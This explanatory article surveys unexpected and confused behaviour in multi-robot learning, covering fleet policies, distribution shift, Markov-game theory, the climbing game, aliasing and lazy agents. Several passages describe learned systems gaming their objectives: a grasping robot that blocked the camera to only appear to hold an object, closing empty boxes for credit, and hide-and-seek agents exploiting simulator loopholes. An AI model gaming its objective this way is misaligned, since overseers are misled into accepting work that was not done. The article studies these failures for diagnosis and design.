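# Unexpected and confused behaviour in multi-robot learning systems

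## Multi-robot learning and the meaning of unexpected and confused behaviour

Multi-robot learning is the branch of robotics in which several robots acquire behaviour from data, and what happens to one robot affects what the others do. The robots may influence one another through shared recordings, as when a server trains one control program on recordings from a hundred machines, or through the physical world, as when two mobile robots learn to get through the same doorway. A group of robots under one operator is called a fleet. In all these systems, the designers choose the data, the network and the goal, and training produces the behaviour. Because nobody writes that behaviour out step by step, designers cannot determine it beforehand by reading the program. These robots occasionally freeze, reach for the wrong thing, or obstruct one another in ways their designers did not plan. Such episodes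 are hard to explain because a flat battery, a programming error and a badly learned rule can all leave a robot standing still.

### The parts of a learning robot

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 two-armed robots that learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Each robot receives the written instruction "Pack the phone". It must then place a manual, a cable, a charger, a phone case and the phone in the box and close the lid. The task has ten ordered steps and takes two to three minutes.

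At any moment the robot's *observation* consists of three camera images, one from the head and one from each wrist, and sixteen numbers (seven joint measurements per arm and two for the grippers). The observation leaves out whatever the cameras miss, so two situations that need different actions can give the policy the same observation. Theorists call this problem state aliasing.

A neural network turns the observation into an internal summary, the *learned representation*, and computes its output from that summary. Training determines what the summary keeps. The packing system's search tool, which compares recordings from different robots, gives an idea of how much detail a summary can lose: it reduces a 16 × 16 grid of image features per camera to 4 × 4 before it compares anything. (The robots' movements come from the full network and not from this reduced version.)

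The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. The packing robots use π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The policy π(A | o, g) gives the probability of a block of actions A given the observation o and the instruction g. Each block holds 30 successive commands, about one second of movement. If a robot carries out a whole block before it runs the network again, its last movements are based on observations about a second old.

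The remaining part is the *training signal*, the information the training program uses to adjust the network. In imitation learning, the signal is a recorded action. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses pairs of observations and actions from human demonstrations to adjust the network until its outputs resemble the demonstrator's actions.

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from a score called the reward. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where a factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The reward can carry very little information. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), robots receive a 1 when an attempt ends in success and a 0 at every other moment, so the reward doesn't show which movement spoiled a three-minute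 attempt.

The packing robots mix the two methods. Their policy learned first from human demonstrations, then from human corrections, and finally from the robots' own attempts, each of which an operator marked as a success or a failure. The last stage copies actions, as imitation does, but uses the outcomes to select which actions to copy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) discusses methods of this family under the name "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

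Both methods suffer from *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) separates shift caused by the policy from shift caused by an uncertain environment. Shift caused by the policy starts with a small error. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a slightly misaligned grasp leads to an observation that appears in no demonstration. The policy has no good example to follow, so its next action may take the robot further from the situations in the training data. A policy with low error on the recorded demonstrations can therefore still fail when the robot performs the task.

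Distribution shift can come from outside the robot, even when the robot makes no mistake. *VLS* (2026) lists changed backgrounds, moved objects and instructions that were absent from training. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), even a mild change of surroundings drastically reduced performance, because the robot had learned to act partly on the surroundings and not only on the target. The surroundings were a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but isn't what makes that action right.

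When the robot's own policy causes the distribution shift, the usual remedy is to collect new demonstrations in the states that the policy reaches. On the packing task, the policy succeeded in 2 of 120 trials after training on ordinary demonstrations and in 95 of 120 after human corrections were added. The corrections also enlarged the data set, so the gain can't be attributed to reducing distribution shift alone, but it suggests that the original demonstrations covered few of the states the policy reached.

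### Sharing a policy and sharing a space

People use "robots that learn together" for two quite different arrangements.

In one arrangement, the robots work separately and share what they have learned. Each packing robot has its own work area, and its movements do not disturb the box in front of another robot. All the robots run a *shared policy*, which a central server trains on an *experience pool*, the common store of their observations, actions and outcomes. Wang and colleagues use the same arrangement with 16 robots and eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots add their attempts to the pool, and the server sends new versions of the policy back to them. Because the pool keeps attempts made under earlier versions, much of it is off-policy data, meaning experience produced by a policy other than the one being trained.

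In the other arrangement, the robots act in the same space. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that, for any one learner, the other agents are part of the environment, so a change in their policies changes how well its own policy performs. If the others are still learning, its environment keeps changing, a difficulty known as non-stationarity. The robots can affect one another without sharing data. Altmann and colleagues trained simulated agents separately and only then put them together, as a factory might combine machines from different vendors.

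The distinction helps engineers diagnose failures. A flaw in a shared policy can appear in many robots that have never shared a space, and an engineer can reproduce it with one robot if the observation and the policy version match. A failure that comes from sharing a space tends to disappear when the engineer removes the other robots.

In many fleets, the robots run the same software and also interact with one another, as robotaxis do in traffic. This combination creates a problem when two robots running the same deterministic policy meet head-on in a symmetrical corridor. Their observations match, so their actions do too, and both wait or both advance.

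### What counts as unexpected

Unexpected behaviour is behaviour that the designers neither intended nor predicted. It may be harmful, harmless or useful. Whether behaviour counts as unexpected necessarily depends on particular people and what they believed beforehand. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by simulated selection. It defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether these came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. It also warns of hindsight bias, in which readers overestimate how easy a result was to foresee once someone has explained it.

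The best evidence of surprise is therefore a prediction that the designers wrote down before the run. Without one, the claim of surprise rests on their memory. Collected anecdotes also do not show how common surprises are. Lehman and colleagues, for example, chose theirs from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

A hardware fault is different from confused behaviour, though a bystander may not be able to tell which has occurred. During one working day with the 96 packing robots, the researchers recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 robots. Nineteen began with a computer or network fault, nine with a fault in a chassis, joint, battery or sensor, and two with a robot that was not ready. The researchers logged these separately from the attempts in which a working robot failed to pack the phone. In one incident, a computer ran out of memory and four robots with consecutive numbers stopped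 within two minutes of each other, which could easily be mistaken for a group effect.

Ordinary software faults can look even more like learned mistakes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes what can happen when a robot's control process crashes and restarts. A command computed for the old process may arrive late, and if the new process carried it out, the robot would move based on outdated information, with no error message. The system's designers prevent this by attaching an identity to each message and discarding those meant for the old process. Without that check, someone watching the robot would probably blame the policy. Some cases are mixed. A camera knocked out of position is a hardware fault, but its images may differ from all those in training, and then both the fault and the policy contribute to the robot's behaviour.

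A badly written reward produces another kind of case, in which the policy scores well without doing what the designers intended. If operators marked every closed phone box as a success without looking inside, training could favour closing empty boxes. OpenAI described a real instance in 2017, in which a robot meant to grasp objects instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Lehman and colleagues put misspecified objectives in a separate category of cases that expose the gap between what experimenters ask for and what they think they are asking for. Such behaviour may well be unexpected, but the objective causes it, and more training on the same objective would probably strengthen it.

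### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that appears when robots interact and is absent when each is tested alone. Altmann and colleagues give a formal version. Let F be a specification, a test that returns true if a system's behaviour meets the requirements and false if it does not. The joint behaviour π of N agents is emergent when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

where ∧ means "and". In the case that worries engineers, every agent passes alone and the group fails. One of their simulated worlds has two rooms with a narrow passage between them, and two agents that must each reach a target on the far side. An agent by itself never has a reason to wait at the passage, so a test of one agent cannot show whether it would. The formula does inherit the gaps in F: if the specification omits blocked passages, a jam will not register as a violation.

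Other writers have tied emergence to surprise. Under a test that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed in 1999, described in *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011), behaviour counts as emergent only if an observer who knows the system's local rules still finds the link between those rules and the global behaviour non-obvious. *On Complexity and Emergence* raises the objection that the surprise wears off once the observer has recognised the pattern, although the pattern has not changed. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) find no consensus on a definition and argue that the concept depends on what an observer perceives and already knows.

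Comparing one robot with several is a more practical test of emergence than surprise, because another laboratory can repeat the comparison. It also distinguishes "emergent" from "unexpected". Engineers may design robots whose interactions produce a formation that is emergent even though everybody predicted it. If ninety-six robots all drop the same charger because of one flaw in a shared policy, the failure may astonish their designers, but it is not emergent.

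### What counts as confused

A robot's behaviour is confused when it fits a different situation from the one the robot is in, or when it wavers between responses to different situations. Observers can recognise confused behaviour by outward signs.

Freezing is the simplest case. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a test of robots on spatial instructions, has a category "no action" for trials in which the policy starts no task-directed movement although the task requires one. In the phone-packing trials, more than eight seconds without substantive progress at any step counted as failure. The same researchers allowed 25 seconds for a stool-assembly task. The threshold is a convention, so counts of frozen robots from different laboratories may not be comparable.

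A wavering robot makes a series of incompatible movements, towards one object and then another. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) treats this erratic behaviour as a class of failure and measures it by how much a policy's action probabilities change over time. A second try at a missed grasp is often sensible, but repetition becomes a sign of confusion when the robot makes no useful change between attempts. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that repetition loops were common in all the policies it compared on real robots. The phone-packing rules end a trial at the third empty grasp in a row.

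The last sign is that the robot continues without hesitation after a failure. In a case from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot fails to grasp a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate, as it would if it were holding the bowl.

"Confused" here means that a robot's movement does not fit its situation, which an outside observer can check. The word does not imply that the robot has beliefs, doubts or other mental states, such as a belief that it had the bowl. The behaviour alone also does not show the cause. A robot may freeze because its policy outputs no useful movement, or because the network link to its server has dropped. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) accordingly classifies failures both by what goes wrong in the visible task and by what goes wrong in perception, planning or the policy. Researchers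 usually have to infer the second from the first, and the inference can be wrong.

### Questions for every example

Nearly every robot combines learned and programmed behaviour. In the packing system, a trained network chooses the movements, while conventional code crops the camera images, delivers the commands and restarts crashed processes. Saying only that "the AI failed" leaves unclear whether the behaviour was learned or programmed, and it may have been neither if the hardware was faulty.

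A behaviour that needs more than one robot may need the others to be present, or it may need only their data. For example, a robot alone in a room can fail because of data that the rest of the fleet contributed to the shared pool.

It matters who established the cause of a behaviour, and how. Developers with full logs can rerun a policy on the recorded observations, whereas a witness with a video can describe little more than movements. But developers also have an interest in the answer. Sometimes nobody has established the cause. When the researchers trained the packing policy further on the experience of only eight robots, its success rate fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that a small fleet's successes were too uniform to cover the failures the policy met. The data don't support a stronger claim.

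The answers also depend on the kind of evidence. Theory can show that a failure must or cannot occur under stated assumptions, but not whether real robots meet those assumptions. For example, the mathematical guarantee for the packing robots' learning method covers a single averaged update of the policy under simplifying conditions, while the real training run made thousands of updates. Simulation lets researchers remove one agent, rerun the same episode and see what changes, so it is the easiest place to show that an effect needs a group. However, it includes friction, worn parts and bad lighting only to the extent that somebody has modelled them.

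Physical experiments include all of these, but usually with few trials. The final packing policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. This is good evidence of ordinary reliability on that task and that model of robot, but a failure that occurs once in ten thousand attempts would most likely not have appeared. Incident records capture some of these rare events and establish that they happened in actual service. However, they can't be used to calculate a rate without a count of uneventful hours, and the account of the cause often comes from the company that runs the fleet.

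A failure detector is a diagnostic program that monitors a running robot and warns that it is failing or about to fail. A test of one shows only how often its warnings match the failures that the testers included. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* describes a detector that looks for erratic movement and lack of progress. The paper acknowledges that these two classes may not cover every failure, that the method has no formal guarantee, and that it is meant to catch failures as they occur, not predict them.

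## What theory predicts when robots learn together from partial information

Theorists usually use Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, to model robots that act in the same space. A Markov game defines precisely how the other robots form part of each learning robot's environment. Several of the failures this causes are simple enough to work out by hand.

### The Markov game

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) defines a Markov game with m agents and a set S of states, each a complete description of the situation. Each agent i has a set of actions Aᵢ. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ), and a reward function Rᵢ(s, a) gives agent i its score. If all agents receive the same reward, the game is fully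 cooperative. In this version, every agent observes the whole state. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a version closer to real robots, in which agent i receives only a private observation oᵢ.

T and R stay fixed while the robots learn. However, a robot controls only its own action, so its experience is an average over what the others do. With two robots, and a partner that follows the policy π₂, robot 1 in effect faces

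T₁(s, a₁, s′) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s, a₁, a₂, s′)

R₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · R(s, a₁, a₂),

where each sum runs over the partner's possible actions a₂. The partner's policy appears in both lines. Whenever that policy changes, robot 1's transition and reward functions generally change with it, even though the floor, the motors and the task are the same as before. This is the formal content of non-stationarity.

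Suppose two robots share a doorway, and a robot that advances scores +1 if its partner waits and −1 if both advance. Early in training the partner waits 90 per cent of the time, so advancing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Later the partner has also learned to advance and waits only 20 per cent of the time, so advancing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. This drop comes entirely from the change in the partner's behaviour, not from the first robot's own policy.

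### The guarantee that learning partners remove

Much of the theory concerns Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just received:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, report Christopher Watkins's 1989 result that a lone Q-learner is certain to reach the best policy under standard conditions. It must keep trying every action, its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and the problem must be Markovian and stationary, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on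 the current state and action, by rules that do not change.

A partner that learns violates the last condition. Its policy changes over time in ways that depend on the history of play, so Watkins's proof no longer applies.

Learning may still succeed when a guarantee is lost. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives a weaker guarantee for repeated games with a single state and a common reward. If exploration decreases in the right way, Q-learners that ignore one another almost surely converge to an equilibrium, a joint action from which no robot can gain by changing its own action alone. The equilibrium they reach may still be a poor one.

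### Experience from partners who no longer exist

Deep reinforcement learning usually uses a replay memory, a store of past steps that the training program samples at random so it can use each step in many updates. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this memory can mislead a robot whose partners are also learning. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The reward and next state depended on the partners' policies when the step was recorded, and those policies have since changed.

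In the doorway example, suppose half the records in memory come from the period when the partner waited 90 per cent of the time and half from the period when it waited 20 per cent. The average value of advancing across these records is (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.1, so advancing appears mildly worthwhile, although it loses 0.6 on average against the partner's current behaviour. Every record is accurate, but the average is misleading because it combines the records as if the partner had behaved the same way throughout.

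This problem goes beyond ordinary off-policy data. When a single robot learns from its old attempts in an unchanging world, an earlier policy chose the actions, but the same actions would still have the same consequences. When its partners are also learning, the recorded consequences are out of date too, so Foerster and colleagues call such records "off-environment" data. Shared experience can also go out of date when no partner is learning, if the world changes. Alonso, D'Inverno and colleagues (2001), in *Learning in multi-agent systems*, draw on biological models in which copying others stops being useful when conditions change quickly, because the others' experience no longer applies.

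Training programs can give old records less weight when the present partners would be unlikely to repeat the recorded actions. They can also label each record with the stage of training it came from. Foerster and colleagues did this by adding a "fingerprint" to each observation, made up of the training iteration and the rate of random exploration at that point. The network could then learn separate values for advancing early and late in training.

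In simulated StarCraft battles with three or five units on each side, the fingerprint greatly improved networks that had no memory of earlier observations. Networks with memory gained less, and nothing in the three-unit battles, because their recorded histories already showed how randomly the partners had been moving, which is a good clue to a record's age. In these simulations, plain replay still outperformed training without replay in every case, despite its stale records.

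### The climbing game

Even with fresh data, two robots can learn a poor combination of actions. Claus and Boutilier showed this with the climbing game, in which two learners each choose among three actions and receive the same reward. Action *a* might be a fast lift, which earns the highest reward when both robots do it but drops the load when the partner lifts slowly.

| | Partner plays *a* | Partner plays *b* | Partner plays *c* | Average |
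|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot plays *a* | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Robot plays *b* | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Robot plays *c* | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best joint action is (*a*, *a*). But at the start of training the partner explores at random, so the robot receives roughly the averages in the last column, which Matignon and colleagues calculate. Action *c* has the highest average and *a* the lowest. Action *c* also has the highest average for the partner, whose averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both learners therefore move to *c*, and the pair earns 5.

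The robots can move on from (*c*, *c*). While its partner keeps playing *c*, one robot can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to *b*. The partner can then raise it to 7 by also switching to *b*. In the run that Claus and Boutilier plotted, the pair climbed this way and stayed at 7. From (*b*, *b*), a robot that tries *a* alone lowers the payoff to −30. To reach 11, both must try *a* at the same moment, often enough to change their estimates, and this becomes steadily less likely as exploration fades. If the designers freeze the policies early, the pair may still be at 5.

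If the partner divides its remaining choices equally between *b* and *c*, the robot does better with *a* than with *c* only when the partner plays *a* more than about 61 per cent of the time, so neither robot has a reason to start playing *a* before the other does.

Larger groups make the problem worse because at least one robot is more likely to be exploring at any given time. If each of n robots independently explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten robots that each explore 5 per cent of the time, this is about 40 per cent.

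A failure of this kind would be hard to see in a warehouse, because the robots would not freeze or hesitate and their movements would fit together. Only someone who knew that a better joint action existed would notice anything wrong.

### Situations that look alike

Partial information also causes a different problem, which can affect a robot working alone. Whitehead and Ballard introduced the term *perceptual aliasing* for an overlap between states of the world and a learner's internal states. Several world states may produce the same internal state, and one world state may produce several internal states, depending on where the sensors point. State aliasing, as used so far, covers only overlaps between situations that need different actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that should reverse if there is a battery charger behind it, but sees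 only forwards, so its view is the same whether or not the charger is there.

Whitehead and Ballard found that aliasing can disrupt learning even when the two situations being confused need the same action. Their example is a row of seven positions, s₀ to s₆, followed by a goal with a reward of 5,000. Moving right is always correct, but the sensors give the same reading at s₂ and s₅, so the learner keeps one value V for both.

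From s₃, the robot can reach the shared reading in one step by moving left to s₂, or in two steps by moving right to s₅. Under the one-step update given above, moving left has value γV and moving right only γ²V, so the learner comes to rank left above right. The robot then moves back and forth between s₂ and s₃. Whitehead and Ballard started the learner with the best policy and found that it moved away from that policy. More generally, they say, such a system oscillates among policies without settling. To an observer this would look like the wavering kind of confused behaviour, even though the same move is best at both aliased positions.

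Imitation learning has its own version of the problem. Suppose that two junctions in a building look alike. The right turn, coded +1, is correct at one of them, which accounts for 70 per cent of visits. The left turn, coded −1, is correct at the other, which accounts for 30 per cent. A designer trains a policy to output a single steering number y by minimising the average squared error,

0.7(1 − y)² + 0.3(−1 − y)².

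The error is smallest at y = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which matches neither turn. A robot that carries out this command veers weakly to the right and may hit the corner. The training program has minimised the error correctly. The error is 0.84 at 0.4, whereas a full right turn on every visit would give an error of 1.2 despite being correct 70 per cent of the time. Collecting more data in the same proportions would only bring the output closer to 0.4.

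Pooling experience can create this problem even when no single robot has it. Suppose two robots work in different buildings with identical-looking junctions, and the correct turn is always right in the first building and always left in the second. Each robot turns correctly when trained only on its own data. If the first robot supplies 70 per cent of a common pool, and right is coded as +1 and left as −1, a shared policy trained in the same way outputs 0.4 in both buildings.

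Memory can remove the ambiguity only if something earlier on the two routes differs. A network that carries information from one moment to the next could retain the fact that the robot passed a red door, just as a robotaxi has to keep track of a police officer it can no longer see. The main drawback is the amount of training data needed. Ten distinguishable observations over five steps make 100,000 possible sequences, and the training data must cover enough of them.

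Another sensor, such as a reader for floor markers, can tell the junctions apart directly, but it adds expense and can break or drift. Whitehead and Ballard tried a cheaper alternative, in which the learner redirects the sensing it already has. Their block-stacking program had eight actions that affected the world or prepared the robot to act on it, and six that only moved its focus of attention. Looking takes time, and the learner needs to know what matters to decide where to look, even though it can only learn this by looking. Their solution also relied on a world without randomness.

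A multi-modal policy assigns a probability to each of several distinct actions, here 0.7 to +1 and 0.3 to −1. It never outputs their average, 0.4, so every movement is a proper turn. The aliasing remains, because the robot still can't tell which junction it has reached. If it picks turns at random in these proportions, it is correct on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of visits, and if it always takes the likelier turn, it is correct on 70 per cent. The robot must also keep to the turn it has picked, because if it picks again at every control step, it may begin a right turn and then swing left. The longer it keeps to one choice, the more slowly it reacts to anything new. Estimates of future reward suffer from the same averaging, and at least one robot fleet uses a value model that avoids it.

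### Rewards for a partner's work

Designers often give a group of robots one common score, such as the number of boxes delivered, because they care about the total and can measure it easily. The credit assignment problem is to work out which robot's actions earned that score. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) explain that when agents learn separately from a team reward, an agent that cannot see its partner receives what they call spurious rewards, which come from the partner's behaviour. If a robot happens to be turning in a circle when its partner delivers a box, its data will associate turning in a circle with success.

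Chance pairings like these tend to cancel out over a long run, but systematic effects do not. For example, robot A might deliver ten boxes an hour while untrained robot B stands idle. When B tries to help, it delivers one box but gets in A's way, so A delivers only seven and the team total falls to eight. B's data correctly show that the team delivers more when B is idle, so B learns to do nothing, although with practice it might have delivered another ten.

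Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem. They found it in experiments where a single central learner controlled both agents. They illustrate it with a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

The learning signal also weakens as groups grow. If each of N robots picks one of two actions at random and the team scores only when all of them pick the correct one, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5ᴺ. For ten robots, this is less than one in a thousand. Lowe and colleagues state that, in a similar game, the chance of a learning step going in the right direction falls at the same rate.

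The remedy that Sunehag and colleagues propose, value decomposition, treats the team's value as a sum of individual contributions,

Q(h, a) ≈ Q̃₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q̃_d(h_d, a_d),

where hᵢ is the history of what agent i has observed and done. Training fits the sum to the team reward, and each agent then acts on its own term. In their two-player maze tasks this worked much better than either fully separate or fully central learning. It assumes, however, that contributions roughly add up. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the broader assumption behind this family of methods, which is that each agent's best action agrees with the best action for the team.

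In the climbing game, the team's payoff is not the sum of separate contributions from each robot. The sum that best fits the payoffs from random play predicts −9.2 for (*a*, *a*), which actually pays 11, and 8.8 for (*c*, *c*), which actually pays 5. The method that prevents laziness would therefore lead both robots to choose *c*, at least at first.

Sunehag and colleagues also recommend giving all agents the same network weights, so that one cannot stay idle while another, in the same situation, works. Sharing weights brings back the problem of two identical robots that meet in a symmetrical corridor and make the same move. For tasks that need different roles, Sunehag and colleagues add an identity number to each agent's observation, which lets the shared network produce different behaviour for different agents.

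### How often such failures occur

These results show that a failure can occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs in real robots. Even in the small games, the rate depends heavily on details. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of the climbing game with plain independent Q-learners, which reached the payoff of 11 in 16 per cent of trials, even though the researchers had tuned the exploration schedule to get the best results they could.

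A related game had two equally good solutions and a penalty of 100 if the players chose different ones. Changing only how quickly exploration faded produced success rates from 0 to 96.6 per cent. When exploration faded slightly more slowly than at the best setting, success fell to about 73 per cent. An engineer who knew the payoffs but not this setting could not have predicted the outcome.

Claus and Boutilier found that learners reached a best solution more often as the penalty for a mismatch shrank towards zero. The climbing game's penalty of −30 makes the best solution hard to reach, and many real tasks may have far smaller penalties for a failed attempt. Matignon and colleagues also list successful uses of independent learners, including controlling a robot arm and having several robots carry objects together. The output of 0.4 depends on a squared-error objective and a 70/30 split, and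 only measurements can show how often robots meet such junctions.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The most common remedy for non-stationarity is centralised training with decentralised execution. In the version by Lowe and colleagues, a network called the critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents during training and estimates how well each is doing. Each agent's own policy receives only its own observations, and the critic plays no part once training ends. This helps because the next state, given the current state and everybody's actions, no longer depends on anybody's policy:

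P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N).

The method assumes that the trainer can record what every agent observed and did. This is often easy in simulation but much harder with machines from different vendors. According to *Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference* (2019), most methods of this kind also assume a common reward, so they cannot handle robots with competing goals.

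Learners can remain stuck in a poor equilibrium even when they have information about their partners. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with learners that recorded their partner's actions and kept a value for every joint action. The better-informed learners did not do much better, because they still chose the action with the highest expected reward given their partner's past behaviour. A central critic used in training also does not help a deployed robot interpret an ambiguous view, because the robot then has only its own observation.

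Optimistic updates address the climbing game more directly. In Lauer and Riedmiller's 2000 algorithm, a learner raises its estimate of an action after a good result and ignores bad results, assuming that its partner's exploration caused them. The learner then values *a* at 11, *b* at 7 and *c* at 5, and chooses *a*. Learners using this rule found the best joint action in all of Matignon and colleagues' trials.

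The proof behind optimistic learning requires a game without randomness. When the payoff for (*b*, *b*) is an even chance of 14 or 0, an optimistic learner remembers the 14 and prefers *b*, although the average is still 7. Success in this partly random game fell to 7 per cent. A compromise method that raises its estimates quickly and lowers them slowly reached 82 per cent. Real grasps and wheels behave somewhat randomly, so a purely optimistic robot would risk mistaking a lucky result for a good action.

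Communication lets a robot respond to what its partner is about to do, instead of averaging over the actions its partner might take. If one robot in the climbing game announces *a*, the other's best reply is also *a*. This works only if the message arrives in time, both robots interpret it the same way, and the sender does what it announced. Matignon and colleagues add that the content must be relevant to the decision. Robots can also learn what to send, but Lowe and colleagues point out that methods for learning this usually need a dedicated channel to carry training adjustments from the receiver back to the sender.

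A fixed convention, such as giving way to the robot on the right, can replace the message. It needs no radio link, but somebody has to foresee the situation and write the rule. If two robots block each other because the rule did not cover their case, the fault lies in the programmed part, even though both robots learned the rest of their behaviour.

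## Simulation studies of learning groups and shared experience

The climbing game has only nine joint actions, so a designer can list them all and see which one the learners are likely to miss. A simulated room full of movable objects allows too many to list, and training in such rooms has sometimes produced behaviour that the simulation's designers did not know was possible.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes teams of simulated agents at OpenAI that learned to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. An agent can move in any direction, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object so that the other team cannot move it. It sees only what is in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone, and it also receives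 readings from 30 range sensors.

A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent of them. After that, the hiders score 1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers score the opposite. The only other reward is a penalty for leaving the arena, so no agent gains anything directly by touching a box or a ramp.

At first the seekers chased the hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to a shelter and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built anything.

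The researchers believed this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. The team called this "box surfing". The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

Reasonable evidence suggests that box surfing surprised the researchers. Quanta Magazine reported in 2019 that they had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, but not box surfing. OpenAI wrote in its own post that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. Both were written after the event, though Quanta Magazine's account lists what the team had expected.

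Box surfing works because the designers programmed an agent's movement command to apply a force to its own body whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box underneath it, the box moves too. The seekers learned to exploit this loophole in the environment's design, while the physics engine, the program that calculates motion and contact, applied the rule as written.

The first four strategies used boxes and ramps in ordinary ways, and the sixth was a defence against the fifth. Baker and colleagues separately report that agents also exploited actual errors in the physics simulation, and that some hiders ran out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes.

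A seeker can ride a box alone, but it needed the group to learn how, because riding a box is of little use until the seeker's opponents have locked the ramps away.

In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and built a small fort around them. The rules did not forbid this, and it did not rely on any error in the simulator.

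These results depended on the training conditions. All six stages appeared when the walls and starting positions varied from game to game. Only two appeared when there were no walls and the teams, boxes and positions were fixed, so a developer who tested only this simple arena would not have seen box surfing. Agents that learned from smaller batches of data at each update never reached the fourth stage.

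The hiders' reward was also a poor measure of their progress. It kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. To follow the agents' progress, the researchers had to track how far objects moved and how many the agents locked.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

The hide-and-seek agents trained together from the start, whereas Altmann and colleagues studied agents that learn separately and meet only afterwards. The researchers trace emergent failures to how designers divide up a task.

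Designers begin with a requirement for the whole system, such as collecting every coin in as few steps as possible. They must then turn it into a reward and an observation for each agent. Training produces policies that meet these local targets more or less well. Even a perfectly trained agent can contribute to a failure if the local targets omit something the overall requirement depends on.

In both simulated worlds, the local targets do not include the other agent. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. It observes only its own position and that of the nearest target.

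One world, "coin-quadrant", has coins along a quarter circle. The first agent starts the same distance from the coins at both ends. If it heads for the lower right coin, the second agent, which started closer, gets there first. The first agent then heads for the nearest remaining coin, but the second agent is closer to that one as well. The first agent follows the second from coin to coin and never collects any. In one example with five coins, the second agent collects them all in 20 steps.

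The other world is the pair of rooms with a narrow passage. Both agents start at the same distance from the doorway, take the shortest route and arrive together. Neither can pass, and both are still stuck there when the simulation stops after 30 steps.

Altmann and colleagues repaired the learned behaviour by changing what the agents observe. In the coin world, a coin now counts as further away if the other agent is on the path to it. This adds four steps to the apparent distance of the lower right coin, so the first agent goes up instead and collects two coins while the second collects three. At the doorway, the left agent receives an extra target that sends it on a short detour. The detour adds two steps and might look like a fault to someone who watched only the repaired version, but the agents no longer meet in the doorway, and both finish in an average of 13 steps.

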